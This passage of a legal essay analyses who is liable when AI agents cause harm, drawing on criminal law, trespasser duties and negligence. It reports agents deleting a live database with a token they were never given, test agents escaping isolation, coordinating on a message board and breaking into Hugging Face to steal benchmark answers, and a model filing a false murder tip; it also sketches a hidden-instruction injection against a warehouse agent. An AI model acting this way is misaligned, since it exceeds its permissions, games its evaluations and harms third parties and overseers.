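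But the doctrine of innocent agency needs a guilty person to start with. In one of Krook's scenarios, the user asks for something lawful and the agent commits a crime to get it, so nobody in the chain has a guilty mind. Anthropic disclosed a similar case in July 2026, in which its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. According to Techdirt, some of the prompts said that everything around the models was simulated, but because of a configuration error it wasn't. A human contractor who broke in after receiving the same assurance would clearly be an innocent agent, but nobody behind the models intended a crime, as the mother with the laudanum did.

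### Recklessness in the instructions and permissions

A court could require less than intent. Krook proposes that users should answer for an agent's crimes if they acted intentionally or recklessly, and should be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. In the English case *DPP v K* (1990), a schoolboy who had taken acid from a chemistry lesson panicked when he heard footsteps and hid it in a hot-air hand dryer. He went back to class, meaning to wash it out later, but another boy used the dryer first and the acid scarred his face. The High Court held that the first boy could have committed an assault if he had been reckless, even though he wasn't in the room and hadn't wanted to hurt anyone. Later cases require the defendant himself to have been aware of the risk.

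Evidence that a deployer was aware of the risk would come mainly from what he told the AI agent to do and what access he gave it. He looks reckless if he tells the agent not to stop until it has a competitor's price list and then turns off every approval step, or if he gives it the company's bank login to tidy a calendar.

Permissions, however, are a less reliable guide than they seem. In April 2026, a coding agent was working on a test copy of the systems of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, when it hit a login problem. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent found an access token for the firm's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the live database. Anyone calling PocketOS reckless could point out that the agent was able to access the token, but PocketOS could reply that it had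 put the agent to work on a test copy and had never given it the token.

Another drawback is that this approach favours people who don't think about risk, because a deployer who reads about escaped agents and goes ahead is easier to call reckless than one who has never considered the matter. The approach also wouldn't work under the CFAA unless Congress amended the statute, which requires intentional access to a computer. Being reckless about whether an agent might break into one doesn't meet that requirement.

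### Judging what the system did

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should use objective standards, because AI software has no intentions to find. A court could ascribe an intention to the system based on what it did, or ask whether the people behind it had met a standard of reasonable conduct. Their underlying principle is that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

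This works well for compensation, because a travel company that would have to pay when a clerk tricked a customer into buying insurance should not escape by replacing the clerk with an agent. But it works badly for crime. Sending a deployer to prison because his software behaved as if it had a purpose would punish him for a state of mind that neither of them had. Even when a defendant acted in person, English law does not require a jury to infer that he intended a result merely because it was the natural and probable consequence of what he did (Criminal Justice Act 1967).

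The standard itself may also be hard to set. People know what to expect of a reasonable clerk, but few have a settled idea of what to expect of an agent that can read 10,000 documents in an hour and then misunderstand a simple notice.

### Tracing conduct to people without making the agent a person

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use an AI agent's behaviour as evidence about the people involved with it. They treat the way the agent pursues goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for care. They map how developers, deployers, users and other AI systems contributed to the harm, to decide who was at fault and by how much. Under their approach, the agent does not become a legal person and owes nothing itself. Mukherjee and Chang compare this with Roman law, which denied slaves legal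 personality but made masters answer for their slaves' business dealings, without limit if the master had ordered the transaction.

One aim is to avoid blaming whichever human happened to be nearest. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

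The stand-in for intent is the weakest part of the proposal. A record of an agent trying forty passwords shows that it was pursuing access, but not that anybody wanted it to. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Those agents may have behaved purposefully, but the user asked only for a report. The safety features are better evidence of intent because people chose them, but they mostly show whether those people were careful.

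### California's AB 316

California has taken a narrower approach. Its statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In California, this would rule out Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Most other defences remain available. The defendant may still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or offer evidence that someone else was partly or wholly to blame. These arguments will be hard to separate from the forbidden one, because a competent lawyer will replace "the agent did it by itself", which is not a defence, with "we could not have foreseen that the agent would do it", which may be one.

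AB 316 also creates no new right to sue. It removes one defense, so the plaintiff must still have a claim under other law and must prove intent wherever the tort requires it. Prosecutors cannot use it because it applies only to civil cases.

AB 316 may make little difference in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. On 29 September 2026, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction but no damages, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The computer-access law covers people who knowingly access a computer without permission. Even if AB 316 applies to a claim by a group that was not itself hacked, OpenAI could still argue that nobody at the company knew of the access.

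### Ferguson's tool

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, rejects the idea that an agent is an independent actor. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticised describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He said that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson wants to use existing law before anyone writes new rules, and thinks "audit trails tell the real story". A company would then need records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

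The remark is persuasive about an agent that does what someone told it to do, but less persuasive about the PocketOS database, which nobody had told the agent to delete. Ferguson can partly avoid this difficulty because the FTC does not need to prove intent. It can act against a practice as unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents of this kind. But a company whose servers an agent has broken into may not be a consumer of anything the agent's developer sells.

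### "By any means"

Suppose a baker in Fresno is locked out of her shop's social media account. A former employee set it up with his private email address and has stopped answering her calls. She gives an agent a browser and a folder of old work files, including a spreadsheet of his passwords, and goes to bed. The agent uses a password from the spreadsheet to open his email, clicks the reset link and takes back the account.

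Suppose her instruction was "recover this account by any means". A court that follows the Ninth Circuit would probably find that she accessed his email. But the words alone don't prove that she intended to, just as a passenger who tells a taxi driver to get him to the airport by any means has not asked the driver to run over a cyclist. Techdirt describes the agents in the July hacks as doing what someone had asked, by any means necessary, but such loose wording is not an order to break in.

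The rest of the evidence might prove what the words alone do not. If she knew that the reset link could only go to his email and that he would never agree to share it, she had left the agent almost no lawful way to succeed. American courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A message to a friend saying "I've turned off the approvals, I don't want to know how it does it" would be strong evidence against her. With evidence like that, the agent is an innocent instrument, and the baker is in much the same position as the mother in *R v Michael*.

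If she had typed "draft a recovery request", she should not face a criminal charge for the same break-in unless she knew that the agent had done something similar before. Writing a letter to the social media company does not require anyone's password, so without that knowledge she would have neither intended the intrusion nor consciously risked it.

The former employee has lost the same privacy in both cases. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, he could argue for compensation in either one, because a human assistant who read his email would have wronged him whatever the baker had asked for. AB 316 would stop the baker from arguing in her defence that the agent had acted by itself. She could still argue that she had no reason to expect an agent asked for a letter to break into his email, but she would have to explain why it needed a folder containing his passwords to write one.

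## What is owed to trespassers, and why the rule rarely fits AI agents

A deployer who is answerable for an agent's actions may still argue that the victim was a wrongdoer. Spring-gun owners often argued this, because the people who sued them were usually trespassers, who had entered the land without permission or legal right.

### The old ranking of visitors

Courts used to base what an occupier (the person in control of land) owed an injured visitor on why the visitor was there. Casebriefs' *Robert Addie & Sons (Collieries) Ltd v Dumbreck*, a summary for law students, gives the usual definitions. An invitee came for a purpose he shared with the occupier, like a customer in a shop. A licensee had permission to be there, but the occupier had no interest in his visit. An occupier had to protect invitees from unusual dangers he knew or should have known about, but only had to warn licensees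 of hidden dangers he actually knew of. A friend who came to dinner was a licensee, so a host owed him less than he owed a salesman he had agreed to see.

Occupiers of land owed trespassers less care than any other visitors. In *Addie v Dumbreck* (1929), a Scottish colliery company ran a haulage system in a field that children used as a playground. Its staff sometimes chased them away, but they came back, and the machinery crushed a four-year-old boy to death. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that he was a trespasser and that the company was not liable. Viscount Dunedin, one of the judges, would have held it liable if the boy had had permission to be in the field.

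The rule let an occupier run his mine or railway without planning for people who had no right to be there. But it did not let him injure them wilfully, or so recklessly that it amounted to the same thing. Dunedin's example was the spring gun. E-lawresources' *Addie v Dumbreck* quotes him as explaining that to set one for a trespasser is "just to arrange to shoot him without personally firing the shot". An unfenced quarry may be as deadly, but it is there to produce stone. A spring gun is there to injure people, which is why the victim in *Bird v Holbrook* could win despite being a trespasser.

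### How the duty grew

Innes reports in *Recent Developments in the Law of Occupiers' Liability to Trespassers* that Lord Diplock called the rule in *Addie* "draconian". He and four other judges abandoned it in the House of Lords case *British Railways Board v Herrington* (1972). In June 1965 a six-year-old boy was playing on National Trust land at Mitcham, a few yards from an electrified railway. He went through a gap in the fence, and the live rail badly injured him. The railway board knew about the gap but called none of the staff who patrolled the line to give evidence. The court could therefore infer that somebody had chosen to leave children at risk rather than go to "the trivial trouble and expense" of mending a fence, a phrase quoted in *Land-owner's Possible Duty to Trespassers*, a summary of the case.

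The five judges each described the new duty differently. Lord Reid asked what "a conscientious humane man" with the occupier's own knowledge, skill and resources would have done, so a national railway had to do more than a pensioner with a crumbling wall. Lord Diplock required the occupier to have actual knowledge of the facts that made an accident likely. Parliament ended the argument with the Occupiers' Liability Act 1984. Under section 1, an occupier owes a trespasser a duty only if:

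- he knows of the danger or has reasonable grounds to believe it exists;
- he knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that the trespasser is near the danger or may come near it; and
- he can reasonably be expected to offer some protection against it.

He must then take reasonable care to see that the trespasser is not injured, and a suitable warning may be enough. The Act gives trespassers no claim for damage to their property.

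The duty is still modest. In *Tomlinson v Congleton* (2003), a young man broke his neck diving into a shallow lake where the council had banned swimming. The House of Lords held that the council had no duty to protect him from so obvious a risk (*No Duty of Care Owed to Trespasser in Relation to Obvious Danger*, Building Law Monthly).

American courts made an early exception for children. In 1873 the US Supreme Court upheld damages for a six-year-old boy whose foot had been crushed in a railway turntable. The rule became known as attractive nuisance, although courts generally no longer require that the danger attracted the child onto the land. Under the American Law Institute's second Restatement, an occupier who fails to take reasonable care is liable if he has reason to know that children are likely to trespass near something that could kill or seriously injure them, and they are too young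 to realise the risk. The burden of removing the danger must also be slight compared with the risk.

The Supreme Court of California went much further in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's flat when a cracked porcelain tap handle severed tendons and nerves in his hand. She had asked her landlord to replace the handle but had not warned Rowland. The court stopped using the ranking to decide such cases and held that an occupier must take reasonable care towards everyone. The visitor's status is only one factor in deciding what is reasonable. Some states followed California, while others gave invitees and licensees the same protection but kept a lower duty to trespassers.

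The third Restatement also requires reasonable care towards most trespassers, except "flagrant" ones. An occupier must not harm a flagrant trespasser intentionally, wilfully or wantonly, but otherwise owes him nothing unless he appears to be in danger and unable to protect himself. The Restatement leaves courts to decide who counts as flagrant, but the term would cover a burglar and not a walker taking a short cut. California's legislature drew a similar line in 1985, when it barred most claims by people injured while committing serious crimes on someone else's property, unless the owner's own conduct was wilful, wanton or criminal.

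### The burglar at the shed door

In England, even a burglar can recover damages for negligence. William Newbery, 76, slept in a brick shed on his allotment in Derbyshire because thieves and vandals kept targeting it. At about two in the morning on 12 March 1988, Mark Revill, 21, and an older man tried to break in. Newbery woke, loaded a shotgun, pushed the barrel through a small hole in the door and fired. The shot hit Revill from about five feet away, passing through his arm and into his chest.

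Revill pleaded guilty to the crimes he had committed that night. Newbery stood trial for wounding and was acquitted. Revill then sued him, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in *Revill v Newbery* (1995).

Newbery was present, but he knew little more than the absent owner of a spring gun would. He could not see through the door, wrongly believed that nobody was in front of it, and was carrying out a plan he had made beforehand. The trial judge accepted that Newbery had not meant to hit anyone, but found him negligent. The judge also found Revill two-thirds to blame, because Revill had chosen at leisure to commit a crime, whereas Newbery was a frightened old man who had just woken up. Revill received £4,033, which implies full damages of about £12,100.

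On appeal, Newbery argued that a burglar should get nothing, because nobody may base a claim on his own crime. All three judges disagreed. Lord Justice Neill thought that Parliament had settled the point in 1984 by giving trespassers a claim without excluding burglars. Lord Justice Evans distinguished between stopping a criminal from profiting and denying him compensation for an injury. Lord Justice Millett pointed out that if the burglary barred Revill's claim, it would do so no matter how excessive Newbery's force was.

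The court could reduce Revill's damages because he won in negligence. *Pritchard v Co-operative Group* (2011) established that a victim's own fault does not reduce damages for battery, as both sides accepted in a later High Court case. A poacher shot by a spring gun today could sue for battery, and the landowner could not have the damages cut by two-thirds, as Revill's were. Since 2004, a claimant convicted of an imprisonable offence committed on the same occasion has needed the court's permission to sue for battery. The defendant also has a defence if he believed that the claimant was committing a crime and that he had to act, and his response was not grossly disproportionate. This defence would probably not help the absent landowner, who had no belief about that particular poacher.

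Neill also thought it irrelevant that the shed belonged to Newbery. The 1984 Act concerns the safety of premises, whereas Newbery was liable for what he did with a gun, just as a friend staying in the shed would have been. The court borrowed the Act's test to decide what he owed a burglar, but it applied the ordinary law of negligence. Harm from AI agents also usually comes from what they do and has little to do with the condition of anyone's land.

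### Strangers who entered nothing

Neither of the usual reasons for a lower duty applies to the roofer whom the lettings agency's AI agent wrongly called a cheat. He had not entered the agency's property, physically or otherwise, or chosen to run a risk. The agency could also have left him alone without giving up any lawful use of its land.

Even in the nineteenth century, the lower duty owed to trespassers did not apply to people outside the occupier's land. In *Barnes v Ward* (1850), an occupier left a deep hole unfenced beside a public road, and a woman walking there at night fell in and died. The occupier was liable because she had a right to use the road.

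A person who publishes an email address does not become a trespasser when an agent writes to it, so the deployer owes them the same duty as anyone else. The deployer might argue that the person accepted messages from agents by publishing the address, and that could justify an unwanted sales message. The duty may not cover purely financial loss, but that limit is unrelated to trespass.

The trespasser rules do fit an agent that controls machinery on private land. Suppose an agent runs a robotic mower on a school field at night, and a girl who climbs the fence to fetch a ball loses two toes. In England, the school's duty to her would depend on the conditions in the 1984 Act. If the mower's camera had recorded children on the field every evening for a month, the school would have had reasonable grounds to expect her, even if nobody on the staff had opened the recordings. Under Lord Diplock's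 test of actual knowledge, the school could have argued that nobody there knew children used the field.

### When the agent is the intruder

An occupier's duty to trespassers covers bodily injury, which an AI agent cannot suffer. If a delivery robot turns into the wrong farmyard and falls into an uncovered pit, the farmer owes its deployer nothing under the 1984 Act, because the robot is property. Disputes are more often about what the people behind an agent owe the owner of a website it has entered.

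Amazon's case against Perplexity is the leading example. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon had refused to let the shopping assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, into its store, but Perplexity declined to give the assistant's traffic a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken federal and Californian computer-access law, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal, then set it aside on 4 August.

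Perplexity had argued that its conduct was nothing like the "breaking and entering" that Congress wanted to prevent (Levy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case*). The judges relied on a narrower point about how the assistant works (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser, on the user's own computer, communicates with Amazon, so the court treated the user as the one who enters.

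An agent that runs in the cloud may be different, because the developer's computers contact the website themselves. Courts might therefore treat OpenAI's Dots, which each have a cloud computer, less favorably. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does.

The judges were concerned that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could make people criminals just for using an AI browser. But a ruling that the user is the one who enters also makes her the obvious person for Amazon to sue. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote in which the court preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. He worries that people could face serious liability for not checking whether every site they visit permits agents. He also accepts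 that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that websites need some legal protection against hostile traffic.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something inconsistent with what its servers were doing. The accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it, because the ruling depended on what those servers did.

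Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the previous evening, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users now see a message stating that unauthorised agents break conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won an important appeal against LinkedIn over copying public profiles, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. But a contract claim is simplest against someone who accepted the terms. In Amazon's case that is the shopper, whom Amazon would presumably rather keep as a customer. A site owner could also sue for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's belongings, but in California the owner must show that the intruder damaged the computer or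 impaired its working, which one assistant making a purchase is unlikely to do.

Whichever claim succeeds, Amazon may block an unwanted agent, as a landowner may lock a gate, but it may not set a trap that wipes the shopper's laptop.

### People who manipulate the agent

The closest parallel to Revill is someone who tricks an AI agent into doing wrong and is hurt by the result. For example, an agent might direct driverless forklifts in a warehouse at night. A thief emails a fake delivery notice containing a hidden instruction to take a pallet of copper pipe to the back gate, then waits in the public lane outside. The forklift brings the pallet but fails to stop at the gate and crushes his foot.

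He never entered the warehouse's land, so he is not a trespasser, but an English court could still reduce his damages to reflect his share of the blame. If his full damages would be £12,000 and he is two-thirds responsible, he gets £4,000. A court in California would make the same calculation. In most American states he would get nothing, because they bar a claimant who is more to blame than the defendant. In a few, even slight fault can defeat a negligence claim.

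The thief's share might well be larger than Revill's. Revill woke Newbery by trying to break in, but Newbery decided to fire, whereas the thief's own instruction set the forklift moving. Still, the warehouse's carelessness was separate from the trick, since the thief did not tell the forklift to drive into the lane without stopping, and it could just as easily have hit a passing cyclist.

English courts would also consider the illegality defence that Newbery tried to use. The UK Supreme Court's *Lewis-Ranwell v G4S Health Services (UK) Ltd and others* (2026) explains the modern approach, which comes from *Patel v Mirza* (2016). The court asks whether allowing the claim would damage the integrity of the legal system. It considers the purpose of the law the claimant broke, any other public policies that rejecting the claim would undermine, and whether rejecting it would be a proportionate response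 to the claimant's conduct.

The thief should recover something for his crushed foot. The law against theft protects the warehouse's copper, and denying him compensation does little to serve that purpose. It would also weaken the warehouse's incentive to run its forklifts safely, and a permanent limp seems a disproportionate penalty for a pallet of pipe. He could not also claim the money he had hoped to make from the copper, because a court can allow one kind of loss and refuse another.

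American courts may be less forgiving of serious crime. In *Barker v. Kallash* (1984), New York's highest court rejected a claim by a boy of nearly fifteen who was injured while making a pipe bomb. The defendants included a nine-year-old who had allegedly sold him the firecrackers he took the powder from.

The manipulator's claim is weakest when the agent does exactly what he asked. If a fraudster tricks a payments agent into emptying someone's account, but mistypes the account number and empties his own, he suffers the loss he meant to cause. He resembles the nut-gatherer in *Ilott v Wilkes*, whom Mr Justice Holroyd regarded as having fired the gun himself, though the fraudster's motive is worse.

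Many people provoke agents without committing a crime. A nine-year-old on a school trip might tell a museum's guide robot that they are playing tag, then fall down some steps when it chases her. She has a ticket, so she is not a trespasser, but the reasoning behind attractive nuisance still supports her claim. Children will obviously try to make a talking robot do silly things, they are bad at judging where that may lead, and the museum could have stopped the robot from chasing anyone.

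The warehouse would be in a much worse position if its night manager had spotted the hidden instruction, seen the thief on camera and let the forklift hit him to teach him a lesson, when he could have stopped it and called the police. That choice would have turned an accident into something close to a spring gun. If the thief sued for battery, the warehouse could not ask an English court to reduce the damages on the ground that the thief had been stealing.

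## Foreseeable harm and the care owed by someone who leaves an agent running

Few deployers would deliberately let an agent hurt someone. Most of those who end up in court will be accused of carelessness, and much of the argument will be about what they should have expected before they left the agent alone.

Someone who leaves an AI agent running may not know who will be harmed or how, whereas the owner of a spring gun at least knew what kind of harm to expect. An agent that answers a shop's email overnight might refund the wrong customer or accuse a supplier of fraud. If it does something nobody at the shop had thought of, the owner will say the shop could not have guarded against it.

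### Three questions about one accident

American negligence law asks about foreseeability at three points, which Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, considers separately:

- **Duty.** A judge decides whether the defendant had to take care to protect people like the claimant. In most states this depends partly on whether harm to them was foreseeable.
- **Breach.** A jury decides whether the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. It considers how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, and what precautions were available.
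- **Proximate cause.** The jury then decides whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless.

The best-known duty case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package containing fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing where she was. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that the jury should decide whether her injury was too remote.

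Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care, but most state courts still do. The difference matters because a judge who finds no duty ends the case before a jury hears it.

Whether someone has breached a duty of care depends on the risk they created, not on the harm that results. In an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, while the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they created the same range of dangers, but they will owe very different damages. A deployer whose badly supervised agent sends a private file to the wrong person is just as careless whether the recipient reads the file or deletes it unread.

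Proximate cause limits liability. A claim can fail at this stage if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if it came about through an unexpected chain of events, or if the victim was outside the group of people at risk.

### How general the description should be

The more detail someone uses to describe an accident, the less foreseeable it seems. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them, an eight-year-old. The House of Lords held that it was enough that anyone could have foreseen a child burning himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

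The Court of Appeal was stricter in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Nobody at the time knew that the heat would make the cover react, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned another worker. The employer might have foreseen a burn from a splash, but the court treated an eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the claim. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, since both victims suffered burns from something that everyone knew could burn them.

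Lawyers will have the same argument about how generally to describe harm done by AI agents. Suppose an estate agency's AI agent merges two calendar entries and sends one tenant's bank statements to another. The tenant whose statements were sent will say that a private document reached the wrong person, while the agency will call it a novel interaction between a calendar and an address book. According to Abungu, both Herbosch and Weil favour the more general description, which here is the tenant's.

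But a description of the harm can also be too general. Everybody knows that software goes wrong, and if that were enough to make harm foreseeable, a deployer would be liable for every accident. A sensible test is whether the deployer could have used the description to choose a precaution. A deployer who knows that the agent may send private documents to the wrong person can hold attachments until the morning, but one who knows only that it may cause harm has no precaution to take except not using it.

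### The hospital that used a scheduling agent

Abungu's main example is a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives low priority to a heart patient who needs urgent surgery, and the patient dies. The family sues the developer. The developer argues that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have predicted it.

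Whether a jury ever considers that argument depends on how the state's courts approach duty. Abungu would change two of the three main approaches:

| How courts approach duty | Example | What could happen to the family's claim now | Abungu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| They effectively presume that harm was foreseeable | Oregon | It goes on to the later stages | No change |
| They presume a duty unless policy reasons outweigh it | Iowa, Nebraska | The developer might defeat it by pointing to the social value of AI in healthcare | Accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security |
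| They look closely at the facts of each case | New York | The judge might dismiss it because nobody could have predicted this scheduling error | Ask only whether someone suffered personal injury through the agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction |

Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause as they are, because juries can already weigh the facts fairly for both sides at those stages. A developer that had carefully tested its scheduling agent could still win.

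Abungu's justification is that developers choose unpredictability. They could build simpler models, such as decision trees, whose workings people can follow, but they usually prefer complex ones that perform better. They also choose to let an agent work out its own steps. He thinks it would be unfair to let them escape liability because of a quality they designed into the product.

The law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to taking foreseeability out of the duty stage. They argue that doing so demands too much of people, and that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful, since people can't guard against dangers they can't foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability remains part of the later stages. This reply works well in the hospital case, where the developer loses only the chance to end the claim early.

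His argument about choice has a different weakness. No decision tree could do most of what people want from an AI agent, so holding a developer responsible for choosing an unpredictable design means holding it responsible for building an agent at all. That is closer to an argument for strict liability than for an easier test of foreseeability.

The proposal also covers only developers, and only for personal injury. It would not help a roofer who loses work because of an agent's email, since that loss is financial. Still, some of the reasoning applies to deployers. The hospital, which did not design the model, chose to let an agent reorder the surgical list without a doctor checking the changes.

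### Negligence as the main tool

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also concentrates on developers, but considers more than physical injury. He defends negligence as the main source of liability for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most agents run. Many earlier scholars preferred strict liability or the law on defective products. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses, and that it better accounts for the technology's benefits to people who do not pay for it.

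He wants courts to extend negligence in two ways. First, developers would owe a duty over economic and emotional harm if a model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would. Second, courts would adopt a malfunction doctrine similar to one in product liability. If a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

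Both changes would help Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into. Its losses were presumably financial, and it would have trouble identifying from outside which of OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. Under the malfunction doctrine, it could point out that a person who entered its servers with stolen credentials would have committed a crime. The risk is that the close resemblance to burglary will lead a jury to hold the developer liable however careful it was.

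Ramakrishnan himself raises the most serious objection, that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Negligence depends on what a defendant knew or should have known, so an engineer's memo about a strange test result may become evidence against the company. He concludes that the law also needs regulation that applies before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

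Outsiders often depend on developers to check their own records for harm done by agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three break-ins by its models, which it disclosed in July. It later discovered that the search had missed some records, including those of a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might have stopped after the first search.

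### The break-in at Hugging Face

A negligence claim over the Hugging Face break-in would depend on when people at OpenAI learned that something was wrong. The company was testing how well its models could hack. Because it wanted to measure their full ability, it switched off safeguards that its public products have, and it ran the tests in an environment that was meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a chronology:

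| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI notices some of this, and sees that an agent is using an improvised message board |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage in an internal service, and OpenAI's security team starts to investigate |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and restarts the tests. Agents regain access to the internet |
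| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and use them to break in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. At first, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

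The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

In early May, OpenAI had a reasonable defence. It could foresee in general terms that a model trying to hack might attack a computer outside the test. But it could say that isolating the test was the proper precaution against that risk, and that nobody would have predicted that agents would pool their work to steal test answers from another company.

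This defence was much weaker by July. People at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet and use the message board, although the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so OpenAI could not gain much by showing that the warning had stayed with one team. OpenAI did respond to the outage by closing one route and removing exposed credentials. A jury would have to decide whether it was reasonable to restart the tests before anyone had worked out what the agents had been doing. It could well find the restart unreasonable, because the tests could have waited.

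OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot". UK AISI reported another on 4 August, from its own hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its normal practice but no longer is.

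Any developer that now runs such tests with internet access and reduced safeguards should expect an attack on a stranger's computer. The tests don't show that someone who asks a shopping agent to find cheap trainers should expect one, because the agents tested had instructions to hack something and lacked safeguards that released products have.

### A false tip about a murder

The second incident involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a much more ordinary task. Anthropic was having it make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police website seeking information from the public about unsolved murders. It wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)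 points out that the page contained no description of the killer.

The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement reproduced in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

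Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, enter personal details or send anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms. A person would still have understood not to submit a false murder tip, but a deployer should know that an agent may miss what a person would take for granted.

Some harm of this kind was foreseeable in July. The list of prohibitions shows that somebody had considered what the model might do to real websites. People use web forms to file complaints and reports, and language models were already notorious for making things up. It was therefore easy to foresee that the model might send a false statement to someone who would act on it, even if nobody had thought of a murder inquiry. Anthropic could easily have prevented this by blocking all submissions or using copies of the pages.

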